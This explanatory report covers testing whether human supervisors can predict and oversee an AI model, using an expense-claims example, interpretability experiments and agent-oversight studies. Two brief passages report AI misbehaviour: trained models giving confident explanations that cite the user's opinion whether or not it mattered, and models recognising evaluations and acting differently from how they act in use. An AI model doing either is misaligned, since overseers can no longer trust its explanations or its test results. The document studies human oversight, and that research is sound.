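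The improvement was much smaller for cues against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts use a score from 0 to 100 that combines detections and false alarms. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34 to 72 for cues that favor an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against one.

When questions were changed in more general ways, training raised the predictor's accuracy by about 2 points, but explanations weren't always the reason. On legal questions and everyday moral judgments, a predictor that never saw the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. An overseer might welcome a more predictable model, but in these cases the higher score isn't evidence of better explanations. Hase and Potts also found that gains on planted cues didn't carry over to general changes, or vice versa.

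Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behavior. The training rewarded the models for reproducing reports by AI agents that had tested edits to the prompt, rather than for helping a predictor. Five LLM predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then used the explanations to predict the effects of prompt edits in new cases.

Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the predictors. Mayne and colleagues did find gains, perhaps because explaining a yes-or-no decision about a patient's record is easier than explaining an odd mistake in an open-ended conversation. Explanations from the trained models helped the weaker predictors and made the stronger ones less accurate.

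Karvonen and colleagues attribute the harm to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. They show how this can happen in another test, which asked Qwen3-8B to explain its verdicts on personal disputes where the user had stated an opinion. Before training, the model named the user's opinion as a cause in about 1% of cases. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to cite the user's opinion, but not to tell when that opinion had changed its verdict.

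Such an explanation may lead a strong predictor to abandon a correct prediction, while a weak predictor has fewer correct predictions to abandon. If experienced supervisors react as strong predictors do, explanations tuned to help a weak LLM could mislead the people who know the system best. Developers should therefore test trained explanations on people and on strong predictors not used in the training.

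## Testing whether a high score means better understanding and oversight

Even if the expense company has a stable answer key, balanced items and enough of them for dependable scores, it doesn't know whether the supervisors who score highest will catch the most mistakes at work. It needs to find that out before using the scores to choose anyone.

### A chain of four claims

Testing specialists once called a test valid for whatever its scores correlated with. Peh and colleagues describe how this changed. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that when an attribute has no single outcome to check a test against, a whole pattern of evidence should fit the intended meaning of the scores. Samuel Messick later merged the different kinds of validity into one concept and named two main threats to it. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its scores can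 depend on something else. In 2013, Michael Kane described validation as an argument in which each claim leads to the next, from people's answers to a decision about them.

For the expense-claims test, the argument has four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a score: the marks reflect knowledge of the model | People who know the policy but have never seen the model's decisions score about 50% | They score as well as experienced supervisors |
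| From the score to other items: supervisors would do about as well on similar claims | A second set of 40 items ranks people in nearly the same order | The order changes |
| From the items to real supervision: better predictors are better overseers | High scorers later catch more mistakes without raising more false alarms | They catch no more than low scorers |
| From supervision to a decision: the pass mark picks the right people | Supervisors who pass do clearly better at work than those who fail | Both groups do equally well, or the test wrongly fails one group of people more often |

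Knowledge of the policy is an example of Messick's second threat, and comparing scores with the floor helps reveal it. His first threat is harder to spot. Each test item directs supervisors' attention to what the model will do with a particular claim, but at work they also have to notice, without a prompt, that a decision deserves a second look.

### What a prediction score should correlate with

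The company could save a lot of work by using an AI literacy test, which covers general knowledge of what AI is and how to use it. One such test, GLAT, has 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that GLAT's internal consistency was 0.80 among 355 students. GLAT scores also predicted people's performance on tasks with generative AI better than their own ratings of their ChatGPT skills did.

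*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) describes AICOS, a longer test with 51 questions, developed with 514 German-speaking adults. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on 12 questions from two older knowledge tests, and at 0.04 with people's ratings of their own AI literacy.

About a fifth of AICOS's questions come from one of the older tests, which makes the 0.58 less impressive. Markus and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.42 between AICOS and a five-question quiz, which they present as evidence that AICOS predicts later performance. But people took the quiz in the same session as AICOS, not later. The quiz also covered computer science and data science, so it provides little evidence of whether they could supervise an AI system.

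The weak link between self-ratings and test scores appears in more than one sample. Verí pooled three studies and got an average correlation of 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies come from the same research program and use versions of the same questionnaire, so other questionnaires might do better. Verheyden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 when asking people about the particular dashboard they were using.

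Satisfaction is no better as a substitute. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. An online calculator supplied the right answers. After each practice case, one group read a useful explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should wait because the monthly payments will be higher. Another read a placebo explanation that gave no reason, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third read no explanation.

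On ten new cases without explanations, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read placebo explanations and 2.9 years for those who had read none. Yet the two groups that had read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

Some ratings did correlate with individual performance. People who said the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (−0.39), and so did people who thought the explanations had helped them (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after a test that showed them their error on every case, so they may have based the ratings on how well they had done. The company should therefore collect self-ratings before supervisors know their scores.

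Random error limits how high any of these correlations can go. If the prediction test has a reliability of 0.68 and AICOS has a reliability of 0.83, their scores should correlate at no more than about 0.75 (√(0.68 × 0.83)), even if they measure the same thing. A correlation of 0.58 between them would therefore imply a true correlation of 0.58/0.75 = 0.77, and the prediction test would be close to another AI literacy test.

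The ranges in the next table are judgments about what a good prediction test should show.

| Other measure | Correlation with prediction scores | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Second prediction test on the same model | About 0.7 | This is the test's reliability |
| Prediction test on a different model | Positive but lower | Some of the skill may carry over |
| AI literacy test | 0.2 to 0.4 | General knowledge helps a little but doesn't reveal this model's habits |
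| Knowledge of the expense policy | 0 to 0.3 | It helps people read the claims, but balancing removes most of its advantage |
| Self-rated understanding of the model | 0 to 0.3 | People judge their own understanding poorly |
| Satisfaction with the model | Near 0 | People can like a system they can't predict |
| Mistakes caught at work | At least 0.3 | This is the reason for testing |

The company should set its own ranges before it sees any data. Markus and colleagues counted a correlation of 0.30 as enough to show that two tests measure the same or a related construct. That is a low threshold, because two tests with that correlation share only 9% of their variance.

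### People who predicted a model better but missed its mistakes

The most direct evidence on whether better prediction leads to better supervision is discouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model.

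Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, and only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw a "clear" model, which showed how much each feature added to the price, while others saw a "black box", which gave only the predicted price. In the clear model with two features, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000.

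In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. For each test apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, a task called forward simulation. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. One group estimated prices without a model. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary test apartments.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's prediction | Error in own estimate |
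|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the clear two-feature model were by far the best at predicting it. But they didn't follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, and their own estimates were no more accurate. They would have done better on average by copying the model.

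The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model didn't account for how unusual this is and priced both far too high. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups' estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts, but people who could see how the model worked made larger errors in estimating the true price.

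A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, with 1,000 people, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and this time those shown a clear model corrected its mistakes as well as anyone else. In the fourth, 800 people skipped the step of guessing the model's prediction. People with a clear model again did worse on the odd apartments, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

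Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded people, so they overlooked the odd layout. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments, because participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction when they gave their own estimate. For the odd apartments, an accurate guess was very high. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the fourth experiment didn't guess the model's prediction.

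People who saw a black box apparently expected the model to allow for the odd layout. They guessed too low when predicting its output, but then made better estimates of their own. So on the apartment where the model failed badly, worse prediction went with better oversight. The same could happen with expense claims. A supervisor who expects the model to refuse the €70 client dinner won't be surprised by the refusal and may click past it, while a colleague who expected an approval may stop and look.

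These experiments compared groups that saw different displays, not individuals with higher and lower scores, so they don't show that a prediction test would fail. The simulation results in the table also cover only ordinary apartments, while a balanced test would include many more of the model's mistakes. The data are public, so researchers could check whether people who simulated the model better than others in their group were better or worse at correcting the odd prices. But each person saw only two odd apartments, which is too few to measure well how reliably an individual detects errors.

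### Knowing more about a system

In another experiment, people who knew more about a system produced worse work with it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produces its suggestions. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

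People who watched the longer video correctly answered more questions about how the assistant worked, but their letters contained 0.67 standard deviations more errors. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the difference in errors is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations. An earlier eight-person pilot had the opposite result. Mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions that its better-informed group accepted, compared with 22% for the other group.

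Rismani and colleagues asked knowledge questions but did not test prediction. The longer video explained how the assistant generates and filters suggestions, which wouldn't help anyone anticipate a planted spelling mistake. A course on where a system goes wrong might have a different effect.

Riedl and Weidmann found a more encouraging link, though they didn't use a prediction test of this kind either. People who were more aware of what the AI knew tended to work better with it. This awareness also varied from question to question, and when language models rated one of a person's prompts higher for it, the AI's reply tended to be better. However, as they acknowledge, a clear prompt may get a better reply whether or not its writer has thought about what the AI knows. Across all 667 people, the ability to work alone and the ability to work with AI correlated at only 0.34, so an organization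 can't assume that its best problem-solvers will also work best with AI.

Their analysis of one-way AI advice is closer to supervision. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Someone who could predict those errors would have had a reason to ignore the advice, but the data don't show whether anyone could predict them.

### New domains, rare failures and long tasks

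Even if prediction scores matched error detection on expense claims, they might not on other tasks. If the company starts using the model to check supplier invoices, knowing how it treats client dinners may not help. Peh and colleagues point out that performance on one task generally predicts performance on another only weakly. The company should test supervisors on invoice items before relying on their old scores.

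Rare failures are hard to include in a test. If the model approves a forged receipt once in every 1,000 claims, a random draw of 40 claims has about a 4% chance of including one, and the company would have to check about 20,000 claims to collect 20. The company can write such claims itself, but it should report those results separately because they don't represent ordinary work. Test items also put people on their guard, much as the warning did in the apartment experiment. Someone who correctly predicts in a test that the model will approve a forged receipt may still miss that mistake at work after the model has made good decisions for months. The company could check this by occasionally adding a forged receipt to the normal queue.

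People supervising an AI agent may have to review dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. The person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The last study tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

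People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A prediction test for agents should therefore focus on individual steps. Predicting a whole task would be too hard, because someone who predicts each step correctly 95% of the time would get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time, if the errors were independent. It would be better to stop the recording at a decision, such as a page with two types of ticket, and ask people what the agent will do next.

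Models sometimes recognize that they are being evaluated, so an answer key recorded in a test may not match how they behave in use. The company should compare its key with the model's logged decisions on similar live claims.

### A validation study for the expense-claims test

The company could run an experiment to test whether prediction helps supervision. Five supervisors are too few, so suppose it recruits 200 employees who know the expense policy. It randomly assigns half to an hour's course on the model's known errors, such as overlooking employees' notes. The others spend an hour learning about the policy and how language models work in general, so that both groups get the same amount of attention.

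Everyone then takes a prediction test on new claims. Two weeks later, they each review 100 other claims with the model's decisions shown, as they would be at work, and flag the decisions they would overturn. The model is wrong on 20 of these claims. The course covered some of these kinds of mistakes but not others, and some of the correct decisions look like mistakes from the course. The company measures error detection with *d*′, which accounts for false alarms.

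The prediction test should use four sets of 40 claims, with a quarter of each group taking each set. Suppose the course raises scores by 6 points on average, and its benefit varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 points. The study would then have about an 82% chance of detecting the gain with four sets, but only a 54% chance with one, because the result from a single set depends too much on which claims the company chose.

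| Prediction scores rise | Error detection improves | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Counts for the test, if better predictors within each group also catch more mistakes |
| Yes | No | Counts against the test: people learned to predict the model without getting better at supervising it |
| No | Yes | Counts against the test: it missed something useful that people learned |
| No | No | The course failed, so only the correlations within each group are informative |

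The correlations within each group matter because the course could improve prediction and supervision for separate reasons. If prediction and detection have a true correlation of 0.5, and their measures have reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.70, the company should expect a measured correlation of about 0.34. With 200 people, the 95% interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.46. A measured correlation of zero would rule out correlations above about 0.14, which would be strong evidence against using the test to choose overseers.

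Trained employees might also flag more of the model's mistakes only because they flag more of everything. In that case *d*′ wouldn't change, and their prediction scores could have risen because they became more suspicious, which also explained most of the difference between supervisors A and B. If people improve only on the kinds of mistakes covered in the course, the scores are evidence only that they know those mistakes. And if AICOS and a short policy quiz predict error detection as well as the prediction test does, the company doesn't need the prediction test.

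The company could also have half of each group decide every claim themselves before seeing the model's decision. Forming their own estimates first seemed to protect people in the third apartment experiment. If that also works for expense claims, changing how supervisors review claims may reduce missed mistakes more than choosing different supervisors.

### Fairness between groups

A test can work well on average and still be unfair to some people. On AICOS, men averaged 29.7 points out of 51 and women 28.1, while people with a degree averaged 31.0 and those without one 26.9. Markus and colleagues suggest the gender gap reflects a real difference in ability. The totals alone can't establish this, because biased questions would produce a gap too.

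The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Peh and colleagues recommend, checks for biased items by comparing people from different groups who have similar total scores. Suppose an item asks employees to predict the model's decision on a claim with a long note. Among employees with similar totals, 40 of 50 native speakers answer correctly, compared with 30 of 50 other employees. The odds of a correct answer are 40/10 = 4 for native speakers and 30/20 = 1.5 for the others, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. The full procedure combines these ratios across all levels of total score. An overall ratio of 2.7 would suggest that the item partly tests reading. The company should then simplify the note, unless supervisors have to read similar notes at work.

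This procedure can't detect a bias that affects every item equally, because the total scores would have the same bias, but the validation study could. If non-native speakers who score 60% catch as many mistakes as native speakers who score 70%, the test underrates the non-native speakers, and a single pass mark would be unfair to them.

Supervisors who have worked with the model for a year should outscore newcomers, so a gap between the two groups isn't a fault in the test. But newcomers should have time to learn how the model behaves before their scores affect their jobs.

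### Setting a pass mark

One way to set a pass mark is to compare people with a reference group. A 12-question version of AICOS has norms from 2,131 adults, whose median score was 8. Verí reports that scores of 4 and 11 mark the 15th and 85th percentiles, but warns that the evidence doesn't validate any cutoff for the workplace. Norms don't help decide whether someone can supervise the expense model, since everyone in the reference group might be bad at supervising it.

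In the Angoff method, judges imagine a supervisor who is barely good enough and estimate that person's chance of getting each item right. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each item. If these average 0.65 over 40 items, the pass mark is 26. Judges should see the pilot results first, because experts who know the model well may not realize how misleading an item is. The company should also check the pass mark against the validation study, for example by testing whether people who score 26 catch at least half of the model's mistakes.

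Measurement error means that some people will pass or fail by luck. The table uses the 40-item test's standard error of about 7 points.

| True score | Chance of passing with a mark of 26 | Chance of passing with a mark of 29 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 29% | 5% |
| 65% | 57% | 18% |
| 70% | 82% | 43% |
| 75% | 95% | 71% |

A higher pass mark keeps out more people who aren't ready but also fails many who are. The right mark depends on how much harm each mistake does. If appointing an unready supervisor does four times as much harm as holding back a ready one, the company should pass people only when it is at least 80% sure they are ready (4/(4 + 1)). If people count as ready when their true score is at least 65%, and the group tested also averages 65%, the pass mark should then be 29.

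A high total score can also hide a dangerous weakness. Peh and colleagues mention a medical examination in which many candidates with high overall marks missed steps essential to patient safety. The company might therefore want to set a separate minimum score for predicting wrong approvals. The test has only about ten items of this kind, so anyone who scores below the minimum should answer more of them before the company draws a conclusion.

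Under the same assumptions, the supervisor who scored 30 is about 88% likely to be ready and the one who scored 24 is about 28% likely to be, so only the first meets the 80% threshold.
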